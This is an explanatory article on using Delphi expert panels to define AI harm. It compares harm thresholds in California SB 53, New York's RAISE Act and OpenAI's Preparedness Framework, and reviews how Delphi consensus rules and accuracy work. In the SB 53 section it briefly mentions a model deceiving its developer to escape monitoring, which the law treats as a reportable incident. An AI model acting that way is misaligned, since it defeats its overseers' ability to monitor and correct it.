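# The Delphi method for building expert consensus on definitions of AI harm

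## What is the Delphi method, and why use it to define AI harm?

The Delphi method is a structured survey for collecting expert judgment. Experts on a panel answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, mainly Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher, developed the method early in the Cold War. RAND did much of its work for the US Air Force, and military planners needed estimates about future weapons and technologies but had no tested theory for producing them. The method has since spread well beyond defence, most notably into medicine, as Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues note in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (2023).

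RAND's first attempts to combine expert opinions were mostly statistical. One project combined the published tips of horse-racing handicappers, which could be checked against the race results within a day. In 1953 Dalkey and Helmer added the method's defining step, which was to send the group's answers back to the experts and ask again. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gives that date and objects to the name, since he saw little that was oracular in the procedure. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the goal as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

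### Four features, and the committee faults behind them

The RAND group designed the procedure to avoid the known faults of committees, and Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, matched remedies to these faults. The best documented fault was dominance. Psychologists had found that a group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and that members' influence on the group did not correlate significantly with their competence on the problem. The remedy is anonymity. Each expert answers privately, and nobody learns who gave which answer.

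Committees also produce what Dalkey called noise, which is irrelevant or repetitive talk that buries the useful remarks. He thought much of it served the interests of the members or the group and did little to help solve the problem. Controlled feedback is meant to reduce noise by having the facilitator, the team running the study, collect the answers and return only a summary of ratings and reasons.

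Committee members also face pressure to compromise, because a committee usually has to report one view. A Delphi study instead reports a statistic, typically the median for numerical questions (the middle answer when all are in order), which doesn't require anyone to agree. Dalkey expected opinions to remain spread out in the final round and made no particular attempt at unanimity. Many later studies do aim for consensus, and use a numerical test, the consensus rule, to decide whether they have reached it.

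The fourth feature is repeated rounds. Dalkey counted only three features, treating rounds as part of feedback, and did not name a separate fault that rounds correct. They plausibly reduce stubbornness, because a panellist can change a number on a form without having to back down in front of colleagues, as someone who had taken a position aloud in a meeting would. Without a second round, the feedback would also come too late to affect anyone's answer.

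These remedies have limits. Anonymity keeps the loudest talker from dominating, but a panellist who answered 5,000 and learns that the median is 50 still feels some pressure to move toward it. Dalkey attributed the convergence he observed to social pressure, fresh thinking and the exchange of information, but said he could not yet tell how much each contributed. The facilitator also gains much of the power that a committee's chair would have.

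Delphi produces agreement, but as Dalkey himself noted, a uniform response is not necessarily a solid one. He reported that the median moved towards the truth more often than not when a question had a checkable answer, but for other questions he could report only that opinions converged. Defining harm is at least partly a question without a checkable answer, so it is important to identify which parts can be checked.

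### Harm, hazard and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm. Harm is actual damage or loss to people, property, institutions or the environment. Risk is possible harm, described by its likelihood and severity.

A recent case shows the difference between hazard, risk and harm. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security holes and write working attacks on them without human direction, even against many strongly defended systems. That capability is a hazard. The chance that somebody uses it to shut down a hospital network next year, combined with how many patients would suffer, is a risk. Harm, in the sense meant here, occurs if the network goes down and patients are hurt.

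The distinction matters for a survey because experts can give the same rating while judging different things. When asked "how serious is AI-enabled hacking?", one expert may rate what the software can do, another the odds of an attack, and a third the damage from attacks so far.

Lawmakers also mix the concepts, sometimes on purpose. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) regulates frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models built with very large amounts of computing power. The statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, including harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator's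 count of incidents under this law would therefore combine harms and near misses.

### Three decisions inside one definition

A definition of harm bundles three decisions, and experts can agree on one while disagreeing on the next.

Defining harm requires someone to decide what counts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's counterpart to SB 53, excludes a loss in the value of equity from damage to property. Such a loss can be measured to the dollar, but excluding it is a judgment about whose losses the law should cover, which measurement can't settle. Both states also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which is another choice about scope. The catastrophic thresholds in both laws count only death, serious injury and property damage, so a model's unfair treatment of a million job applicants would not itself count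 toward them.

The next decision is how to categorize harm. The two laws sort it by whether people or property suffer, and also by what the model does: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Researchers can test some of this against evidence by checking whether recorded incidents fit the categories, or whether two categories share a cause. But the best categories also depend on their purpose. An engineer looking for something to fix will want to sort harms by cause, and an insurer will probably want to sort them by type of loss.

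Finally, the panel has to decide how many levels of severity to use and what example or number anchors each one. This involves factual questions that may be hard to answer, such as whether a given attack would injure ten people or ten thousand. It also involves value judgments, such as whether a serious injury should count as much as a death, or how many dollars of damage belong on the same level as fifty casualties. A severity scale needs answers to both kinds of question, and a panel's final rating does not show which ones its members disagreed about.

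### The thresholds that legislators and OpenAI chose

The differences are large in practice. The table compares two state laws with the *Preparedness Framework*, in which OpenAI sets out how it handles the most dangerous capabilities of its models. OpenAI's numbers come from a footnote in the April 2025 version.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | OpenAI Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
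| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm |
| People | Death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people" | Death of, or serious injury to, "more than fifty people" | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" |
| Money | "more than one billion dollars" in damage to, or loss of, property | "more than one billion dollars" in damage to, or loss of, property, lost equity value excluded | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
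| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use; OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 |
| Main consequence | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours | Safeguards that depend on a model's capability level |
| Text | AGORA | New York State Senate | OpenAI |

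Only one of the two statutory thresholds is in force so far. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, gives California's starting date, and the New York State Senate's official code page gives New York's.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop a release in either state. In California, a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train) must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and comply with it. It must summarise its risk assessments when it deploys a new model and, by default, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. These duties apply whether or not any model comes near the threshold, which determines what the company has to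 look for. If a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, the company must also report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The wording leaves it unclear whether an attack that could have injured hundreds but actually injured ten counts as a catastrophic risk that materialised.

New York imposes much the same duties but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

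At OpenAI the number is less directly tied to action. It sets the scale of harm that the framework is meant to prevent, while the obligations depend on a model's capability level. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the cybersecurity entries. A model at the High level needs security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. The Critical level, which OpenAI assigned to Astra, requires stronger safeguards. In effect, the company acts on a hazard, and a footnote defines the harm it wants to prevent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* covers OpenAI's plan to rewrite the framework, which may change either part.

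If OpenAI's plurals are read as low as possible (2,000 people, $200 billion), its threshold is about forty times the states' figure for people and two hundred times their figure for money. An accident that killed 300 people would count as catastrophic in California but fall below "severe" at OpenAI. OpenAI's footnote adds that its safeguards also address many lesser harms, and that it set the bar high to give the gravest risks the attention they deserve. Because definitions differ this much, panelists asked to rate the chance of "severe" or "catastrophic" harm without being given a number could interpret the terms very differently.

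The pairs of numbers also imply a dollar value per casualty, though probably nobody intended one. One billion dollars divided by fifty people is $20 million per casualty. OpenAI's figures, on the same low reading, give $100 million. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) reports that the original RAISE Act set its thresholds at 100 people and one billion dollars, which gives $10 million. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the 2026 amendment. New York's legislators halved the number of people, which doubled the implied value per casualty.

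The two states now have the same threshold mostly because New York copied California's definition almost word for word, so the match provides little independent confirmation. California's figure also seems to have changed. A California State Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier draft of the same bill, uses "more than 100 people".

### What a panel could and could not settle

The legislative findings in SB 53 contain a case for transparency and incident reporting but no reason for setting the threshold at fifty people. The statute also does not require a scheduled review of that number. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

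A Delphi panel could include doctors, security engineers, economists and lawyers, none of whom knows enough alone to write a severity scale. Anonymity would let an employee of an AI company disagree with the company's public position. A well-documented study would also record the experts' reasons and how far apart they remained. SB 53's findings contain no such record for the number fifty. The largest study of AI risk, which drew on 272 experts and appeared in June 2026, used an existing scale of harm and stated that agreeing on one would take a separate Delphi study.

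The case for using Delphi is fairly good for the factual parts of defining AI harm, but Dalkey was cautious about value judgments from the start. In 1969 he wrote that the experiments had dealt only with factual judgments, although organisations were already using Delphi to list their objectives and divide 100 points among them. He noted the prevailing view that value judgments cannot be true or accurate in any clear sense, but he reasoned that if a group is estimating some "correct" value, three things should follow. The answers should not look arbitrary, as they would if they were spread evenly or piled up at both extremes. They should converge after feedback. And two very similar groups should reach similar judgments and move in the same direction between rounds. He planned experiments on all three, but he already had some evidence that the second might fail, because feedback produces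 very little convergence when people report how they personally feel about a question.

Two panels of engineers from the same few companies could pass all three tests and still share a blind spot, so passing proves less than it seems to. Dalkey warned that systematic procedures lend an "air of objectivity" that may be spurious. Failing the tests is more informative. If a panel splits into two camps over whether lost jobs count as harm, and stays split after everyone has read everyone else's reasons, the facilitator has good reason to suspect a dispute about values, which another round of the same questionnaire is unlikely to resolve.

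## How does a Delphi study run, from the first questionnaire to a declared consensus?

In a classical Delphi study, panellists first say which issues are worth rating, then go through rounds of rating and feedback. Khodyakov and colleagues report in their RAND manual that many studies stop after two or three rounds.

In an invented example, a panel of twenty experts rates the statement "unauthorised access by an AI system counts as harm even if nothing is damaged" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Anyone keeping a register of AI incidents would need an answer to decide whether to include a break-in that changes nothing. At every step the facilitator makes a choice that can change the verdict, sometimes without any panellist changing their mind.

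### Framing the question

The facilitator first has to decide whether a Delphi study suits the question. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend the method for forward-looking topics where expert opinion is the only evidence, and for complex issues with no right or wrong answer. They advise against it where good evidence already exists or where the study needs a large representative sample. By these criteria, a Delphi study is suited to deciding whether access alone counts as harm, but not to finding out how often AI systems broke into computers last year, because someone could count the recorded cases.

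The wording of a statement can also distort the ratings. "Unauthorised access is a serious harm" would combine two questions, whether access is a harm and whether it is serious, so a panellist who thought it a trivial harm and one who thought it no harm at all might both answer 2. The invented statement avoids that problem but doesn't say what the definition is for. A lawyer might want access alone to count in an incident register but not in a criminal statute, and she would have to guess which the facilitator meant. If half the panel guesses each way, the ratings will show a disagreement that a phrase stating the purpose would have prevented.

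All else being equal, a response scale with fewer options makes consensus more likely, and Khodyakov and colleagues warn that such a consensus may be an artefact of the scale. Some methodologists prefer an even number of options, which removes the midpoint and forces a positive or negative answer. Others object that this leaves no room for uncertainty.

They also disagree about whether to offer "I don't know" as an answer. The RAND team recommends leaving it out, arguing that experts can give a best guess and revise it later. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, asked Delphi practitioners what a Delphi report should contain. They made every rating compulsory, so they let panellists answer that they could not evaluate an item. Their approach seems safer for AI harm, because a panel that mixes doctors with security engineers will include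 people who know little about some items. If those people have to guess, their guesses count as much as the informed ratings.

### Choosing the panel

Facilitators normally pick panellists for their expertise, so their idea of who counts as an expert affects the result. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's creators, preferred people with a broader view to very narrow specialists. Khodyakov and colleagues accept lived experience as a form of expertise for some topics. For AI harm, that could mean inviting people whose accounts or medical records an attacker has opened.

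The makeup of the panel can decide the result before the first round. Security engineers may well regard any break-in as harm, while economists may look for a loss before calling it harm. A panel of fifteen engineers and five economists could then reach 75% agreement even if no economist agreed. If the facilitator suspects such a divide, the RAND manual offers two designs. Separate panels for each group bring out the differences, while one mixed panel with equal representation tests for common ground.

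The number of panellists depends mostly on how they will interact. Panels that meet in person usually have 9 to 18 members, online panels with a discussion board about 40 to 60, and online panels without discussion can have hundreds. Facilitators should recruit more people than they need, because it is not rare for half or more to drop out. In the study by Niederberger and colleagues, most of the losses came before the end of the first round. They identified 1,072 people who had published Delphi research and reached 934 by email. Ninety-one completed round one, and 56 completed round three. A 10% response is weak evidence of what Delphi practitioners in general think, although the panel's mix of countries and disciplines stayed similar across the rounds.

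Some facilitators give more weight to panellists who feel confident or rate their own expertise highly. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against this unless similar studies have shown that it helps. They also prefer to keep research team members off the panel, since the people who wrote the statements are likely to have views about them.

### An open or a pre-written first round

In an open first round, panellists name the harms they think the study should cover. The facilitator then merges duplicates and turns the suggestions into statements for the panel to rate. This takes time, and merging gives the facilitator some subtle influence, since they can treat "someone read my messages" and "someone accessed the server" as one statement or two.

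A pre-written list of harms saves a round but limits the panel to what the facilitator thought of. If the facilitator drew the list from California's or New York's catastrophic-risk law, it would start with death, injury and property damage. It might leave out bare access and the unfair treatment of job applicants, and the panel then couldn't accept or reject them as harms.

A Delphi study can give panellists a prepared list of items and also let them propose their own. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, used a Delphi study to write a checklist for reporting consensus research in medicine. They took 56 candidate items from a systematic review, and their steering committee voted on what to keep, combine or add. The panel received the resulting 41 items and could propose others, which added seven after round one. The committee also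 sent the panel a list of what it had excluded, a simple safeguard that at least let panellists see what they were not being asked about.

Many facilitators in medicine also send panelists a summary of the evidence before the first rating. This gives a mixed panel a common starting point, but it can influence their ratings. A briefing on bare access that opened with an attacker silently copying patient records would probably produce higher ratings than one that opened with a harmless probe. Jünger, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care*, therefore call for piloting both the briefing and the questionnaire, preferably with people who resemble the panel. They had reviewed 30 Delphi studies that produced guidance on palliative care, which aims to relieve the suffering of seriously ill patients, and found that only five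 reported piloting the questionnaire.

### Feedback and re-rating

After each round, the facilitator summarises the ratings and comments in a report that busy panellists will read. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, a good report gives a central value such as the median, a measure of spread, the panellist's own earlier answers, and the reasons behind different ratings. Many studies leave out the panellist's own answers because ordinary survey software cannot produce individual reports. Panellists who have forgotten their answers then can't tell whether they were far from the group's.

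The facilitator's choice of which reasons to report is harder to audit than the choice of statistics. Suppose six panellists write that access violates privacy and two write that counting every intrusion would swamp the register. The facilitator could summarise each argument in a line, or list six near-identical comments against two. Either way, the panellists could not tell what the full set of comments looked like. In the study by Niederberger and colleagues, panellists received a summary of arguments before round two but only statistics and their own earlier ratings before round three, because few new arguments had come in and the team had already worked those into the wording. This was reasonable, but it meant that panellists in the final round were responding mostly to statistics, and some changes in their ratings may have come from conformity.

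Facilitators often improve the wording of items between rounds. If a facilitator changed "even if nothing is damaged" to "if the owner has to investigate", agreement might rise from 50% to 80%, but the panel would have agreed to a different statement. To deal with this, Gattrell and colleagues treated any item whose meaning had changed as new and showed panellists every alteration.

The facilitator must also decide whether to ask again about items that have already reached the threshold. Niederberger and colleagues removed them. Twenty-one of the 38 items in their final guideline passed in round one, so panellists rated those items only once, as in an ordinary survey, and never reconsidered them after seeing feedback. Gattrell and colleagues required each item to pass in at least two rounds. This takes more of the panellists' time, but it is much closer to the purpose of a Delphi study, which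 is to have experts reconsider their judgments in light of the group's responses.

Panellists typically get one to eight weeks for a round. Khodyakov and colleagues warn against rushing them, because people under heavy time pressure may concentrate on finishing. If there are too many rounds, dissenters may likewise move towards the majority just to finish, which researchers call forced consensus.

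### When does the panel count as agreeing?

The invented panel's ratings changed as follows between the first and the third round.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists in round one | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Panellists in round three | 1 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Opinion has moved towards agreement, with the median rising from 3.5 to 4. The consensus rule determines whether the facilitator may announce a consensus.

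The simplest rule uses percentage agreement, the share of panellists who choose one of the top ratings. Ten of the twenty chose 4 or 5 in round one, and fourteen did in round three, so agreement rose from 50% to 70%. Under a 75% rule, the statement fails by one person. If the facilitator treats the four panellists who chose 3 as neutral and leaves them out, agreement becomes fourteen out of sixteen, or 88%, and the statement passes. Gattrell and colleagues kept neutral votes in the total, which is the stricter choice. The statement would also pass, with 78% agreement, if the two panellists who gave ratings of 1 and 2 had dropped out before the last round.

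A second rule uses the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With twenty ratings sorted from lowest to highest, the 25th percentile lies between the fifth and sixth ratings, and the 75th between the fifteenth and sixteenth. In round one those points are 2 and 4, so the range is 2. In round three they are 3 and 4, so the range is 1, and the statement passes if the rule requires a range of 1 or less. The outer ratings can be extreme without affecting the result. If four panellists instead of one had chosen 1 in the final round, the range would still be 1 as long as the rest stayed at 3 or above.

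Some facilitators measure closeness to the median instead. In round three, eighteen of the twenty panellists (90%) are within one point of the median, and eleven (55%) are exactly on it. The statement passes if the rule requires at least 90% of panellists to be within one point of the median and more than 50% to be exactly on it. It would fail if the rule required more than 60% to be exactly on the median.

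| Rule | Round one | Round three | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% choose 4 or 5 | 50% | 70% | Fails |
| Interquartile range of 1 or less | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, over 50% on it | 50% within, 0% on it | 90% within, 55% on it | Passes |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, over 60% on it | 50% within, 0% on it | 90% within, 55% on it | Fails |

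The zeros in round one are a quirk of even-numbered panels. The median fell at 3.5, which nobody could choose.

Percentage agreement measures how many panellists endorse the statement, while the other rules measure how close together their ratings are. If all twenty had chosen 3, the statement would pass every rule in the table except the first, even though nobody favoured it. Percentage agreement therefore seems the better main rule for a definition that a regulator might adopt, with a measure of spread beside it to show whether the minority is mildly doubtful or firmly opposed.

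Panel size can also affect some consensus rules more than others. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, ran 1,000 simulations of a three-round Delphi study with panels of 6 to 50 people. Of the nine measures they compared, the interquartile range depended most on panel size, scoring 0.396 on a scale from 0 (no dependency) to 1 (full dependency). The next highest score was 0.130. A facilitator who borrows an interquartile range rule from a study with a much larger or smaller panel may therefore apply a stricter or looser test than intended. The number of questions barely affected any of the nine measures.

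Kendall's W, a coefficient of concordance, is for rankings, so it can't be applied to one statement alone. It measures whether panellists put several items in the same order. With m panellists and n items, the facilitator adds up the ranks each item received, takes the squared distance of each total from the average total, and sums these into S. Without tied ranks, the formula is:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

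W is 1 if everyone gives the same order, and 0 if all the items have equal rank totals. Suppose three panellists rank a death, a stolen database and an hour's outage. Two rank them in that order, and the third puts the database first and the death second. The rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, their average is 6, S is 14, and W is about 0.78. A high W would help a facilitator put the levels of a severity scale in order, but not decide how severe each level should be. If one panellist rated the three harms 5, 4 and 3 and another rated them 3, 2 and 1, their rankings would match, but they would disagree about how bad each harm is.

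### Agreement, stability and the decision to stop

Stability means that the panel's answers change little from one round to the next. If ten panellists choose 1 and ten choose 5 in two successive rounds, the panel is stable but far from agreement. Jünger and colleagues consider stable disagreement informative because it shows where perspectives on a complex issue differ.

Judging whether the invented panel's ratings have stabilized requires comparing consecutive rounds, so the counts from rounds one and three are not enough. If agreement was already 70% in round two, with much the same ratings, another round would be unlikely to produce the missing vote. If it was 60%, ratings were still changing, and agreement might reach the threshold in round four, either because panelists were persuaded or because they were tired.

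The RAND manual recommends checking stability by either looking at changes in spread or running a statistical test that doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, such as the Wilcoxon matched-pairs test, which compares each panellist's rating with their previous one. In a panel of twenty, finding no significant change is weak evidence of stability, since the test could easily miss a modest shift. Comparing only the totals can also hide changes, because the totals may stay the same if three people move up and three others move down.

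The facilitator can stop when the panel agrees, when its answers stop changing between rounds, or after a fixed number of rounds. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend fixing the number in advance and generally advise against waiting for consensus, because doing so can pressure dissenters and hide important differences. A fixed number also lets the study end with some items agreed and others openly disputed. That is probably the most honest outcome for a definition of harm, provided the facilitator has decided beforehand what to do with the disputed items.

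Many published Delphi studies have been careless about defining consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 English-language Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Ninety-eight claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. The most common definition was percentage agreement, used in 25 studies, with a median threshold of 75%. Seventy studies stopped after a specified number of rounds, and in 23 the decision to stop was related to reaching consensus.

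Researchers concluded in 86 studies that their panel had reached consensus, but in only 42 of those had they specified a threshold beforehand. The panels in the other 44 may have really agreed, but readers can't rule out that the researchers chose a standard their results would meet. That would be easy to do with the invented statement, which passes two of the four rules in the table. When the RAND team applied five types of consensus measure, the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none.

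Jünger and colleagues found better practice in palliative care, where 25 of 30 studies defined consensus and 22 did so in advance. Their review covers one specialty and ends in 2015, so it can't show that Delphi studies in general have improved since Diamond's sample.

Facilitators can also override a rule set in advance. Gattrell and colleagues had required 80% agreement in at least two rounds. An item on reporting the involvement of patients and the public failed because it received 87.5% in round one, 73.1% in round two and, after the team revised it, 76% in round three. It would have entered the checklist after round one if the team had removed items from later rounds as soon as they passed, as Niederberger's team did. It would also have entered if the threshold in the last round had been 75%. The steering committee then restored it by a unanimous vote of eleven. Its members thought panellists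 had disagreed over terminology and over whether the item applied to every study, and they considered patient involvement essential in many situations. They may well have been right, and they reported the decision openly, but a reader who saw only the finished checklist would not know that the item was included on the committee's authority rather than the panel's.

### RAND/UCLA, real-time and other variants

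The term "modified Delphi" has no fixed meaning. Ten of the 30 palliative care studies used it, and only two explained what they had modified. In nine other articles, Jünger and colleagues found modifications that the researchers had not labelled as such.

In health care the term often refers to the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which researchers designed to identify treatments that doctors overuse. A panel of 9 to 18 experts receives a review of the evidence in place of an open first round. Each expert works alone, rating from 1 to 9 how appropriate a treatment would be for a series of patients. Each panellist then gets a report showing the spread of ratings, their own answers and which cases lack consensus. The panel meets for one or two days to discuss those cases with a moderator, then rates them again. Some panels finish by rating whether the appropriate treatments are also necessary.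 The method has its own consensus rule, which uses both the median and the variation in ratings, so the facilitator has fewer decisions to make.

The meeting is useful for definitions because a lawyer and an engineer who had read "counts as harm" differently would probably find out within minutes, whereas by questionnaire they might go through three rounds without noticing. Ratings can stay private, but the discussion is not anonymous, so a dominant talker can sway the group, which Dalkey wanted to prevent. RAND's online platform, ExpertLens, offers a compromise in which panellists discuss their ratings on a moderated message board under identifiers that may show their professional group but not their name.

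A real-time Delphi study has no rounds. Panellists log in, see the current median, spread and comments, and change their answers as often as they like while the study is open. The feedback they see depends on when they log in. Someone who logs in on Monday might see a median of 2 from five early ratings, while someone who logs in on Friday might see a median of 4 from eighteen. The first panellists see either a simulated group answer or nothing until enough others have replied. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, studies of the real-time format have found results similar to those of conventional Delphi, and the format may reduce dropout. They advise against using it to study how exposure to other views changes opinions, because panellists have not all seen the same views. The facilitator also has to define stability over a period of time rather than between rounds.

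Other variants change the aim. A Policy Delphi, for instance, deliberately brings out opposing positions.

### What a finished report should contain

Readers can judge most of these choices only if the facilitator reports them. Three sets of guidance cover Delphi reports, and the RAND manual includes a tool for appraising them, but none was written for AI. Jünger and colleagues wrote *CREDES* for palliative care, though they suggest using it more widely. ACCORD covers every kind of consensus method in biomedicine. DELPHISTAR, by Niederberger and colleagues, covers health and the social sciences, which probably makes it the closest fit for a study of AI harm. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* notes that no guideline for Delphi reports is widely adopted yet.

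CREDES covers how to conduct a Delphi study as well as how to report it. Under CREDES, researchers should justify using Delphi and any changes to the method, and set a consensus rule in advance unless the study is exploratory. They should also decide beforehand what happens to items that never reach consensus. To limit bias, Jünger and colleagues suggest having an independent researcher coordinate the study and an outside body review the final draft. A copy of the checklist, *CREDES Criteria*, includes a flow chart of every stage, including the processing of answers between rounds.

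ACCORD covers what authors should report, not how they should run the study. They must define consensus, justify that definition, and state whether items that met it stayed in later rounds. They must also state whether the steering committee took part in the panel's decisions, which would reveal a case like the restored item on patients. DELPHISTAR usefully adds that authors should explain how they dealt with dissent and what they did about expertise or perspectives that were missing or deliberately left out. If a panel on AI harm had no labour economists, for example, the authors would have to say so.

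The differences are largest on points that a reader might take for granted.

| | Khodyakov and colleagues: RAND tool | Gattrell and colleagues: ACCORD | Niederberger and colleagues: DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 16 | 35 | 38 |
| Consensus rule | Set in advance with the rest of the analysis | Definition and the reason for it | Definition and how the team measured it |
| Anonymity | One of four core items | Whether planned, for whom, and how protected | No item (49% support) |
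| Pilot test | Separate item | Describe it, or state that there was none | No item (42% support) |
| Dates of the study | Recommended in the manual, no separate item | Start date and length of each step | No item (67% support) |

The percentages in the last column are the shares of the DELPHISTAR panel that rated the item 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale of importance. An item needed 75% to be included, and from round two the team dropped any item below 50%. Anonymity, a defining feature of the method since the 1950s, missed 50% by about one vote and was dropped before round three. A researcher could therefore follow every item in DELPHISTAR without reporting whether panellists knew who had said what. Anyone using it for AI harm would do well to add ACCORD's items on anonymity, piloting and dates. Dates matter especially for AI harm because experts who rated AI-enabled hacking early in 2026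 were judging much weaker systems than those available by that autumn.

Readers use the RAND tool to assess a finished study. They answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions and then rate the study's overall quality from high to critically low. Four core items cover anonymity, repeated rounds, statistical summaries and controlled feedback, and a "no" on any of them should lower the rating by at least one level. The other twelve cover matters such as the justification for using Delphi, the choice of experts, dropout, the wording of questions and ethics. A "high" rating means that the study reasonably represents the panellists' views, but none of the items tests whether those views are correct.

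## How accurate have Delphi forecasts been?

Researchers can check a panel's accuracy by asking about facts that the researchers know and the panelists don't, or by asking for forecasts and waiting to see what happens. Experiments with known facts suggest that Delphi usually makes a group's estimate a little more accurate. Long-range Delphi forecasts have a much worse record, and some were too vague to score.

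### The bombing estimate

In an experiment Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four were economists, and the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After several rounds, the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360.

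Nobody has tested whether the true number lay in that range, so the experiment shows only that a small panel can converge. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that estimates also converged in most of RAND's later experiments.

### Telephones in Africa

To measure accuracy, Dalkey needed questions whose answers he could look up. In 1968 his team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate quantities from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students worked in 14 groups of 11 to 30, usually on 20 questions at a time. After each round they saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again.

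Participants' first answers to a question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Feedback narrowed this range considerably but improved accuracy only modestly. Dalkey compared the first two rounds on 220 questions and found that the median moved closer to the truth on 89, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time. Dalkey called the improvement "not particularly impressive", although it was very unlikely to be due to chance and losses did not outnumber gains in any of the eleven groups he counted.

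The feedback seems to have caused the gain. When one group answered again a day later without seeing any group results, nine medians improved and nine got worse. When another did so after half an hour, four improved and seven got worse.

In one experiment, students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the group's earlier answers gave their reasons, and everyone read a summary of them before the third round. Dalkey found that these students were no more accurate as a group than a control group that saw only the statistics. Defenders of Delphi usually stress the exchange of reasons, which this result does not support. But the students were all drawing on much the same general knowledge, and Dalkey pointed out that he had never tested feedback containing hard information. Reasons are probably worth more on a mixed panel of experts than among these students, because a doctor can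 tell a security engineer how long a ward can run without its computers.

Asking students for a low, middle and high estimate of each quantity, instead of a single number, looked more promising. In one group of 30 that answered this way, ten medians improved between rounds and only one got worse. This was the best result in the series, but there was no control group for comparison.

For readers of Delphi reports, the most useful finding is that close agreement in the first round, before any feedback, was a fairly good sign of accuracy. When the students' answers lay close together and their average self-rated competence was high, the group median was typically within about 15% of the truth. With equally high self-ratings but widely scattered answers, the median was typically off by a factor of nearly five, though this happened on few questions. The students' individual self-ratings were much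 less useful, and a subgroup of the most confident students was no more accurate than the whole group.

After feedback, the spread of estimates shrank far more than the error did. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". Agreement that appears only after panellists see the median is therefore weaker evidence than agreement in the first round. Facilitators should publish the first-round spread beside the final one, because the final spread alone makes the panel look better informed than it is.

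All of this evidence comes from students answering factual questions of the kind found in almanacs. Dalkey thought that results for short-range predictions were much the same, but he wanted more controlled tests before relying on that.

### Why a simple average is hard to beat

Instead of using Delphi, a facilitator could have the experts meet and talk, or could send out one questionnaire and take the median or mean of the replies.

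Dalkey's team compared face-to-face discussion with questionnaires. Ten graduate students split into two groups of five, and each group answered some questions by discussion and others by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7, which is suggestive but could easily be chance. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Students using Delphi were more accurate on 13, and students using whatever methods they liked were more accurate on 2. When two of the Delphi teams then met to discuss some of the indices, they made most of their forecasts worse.

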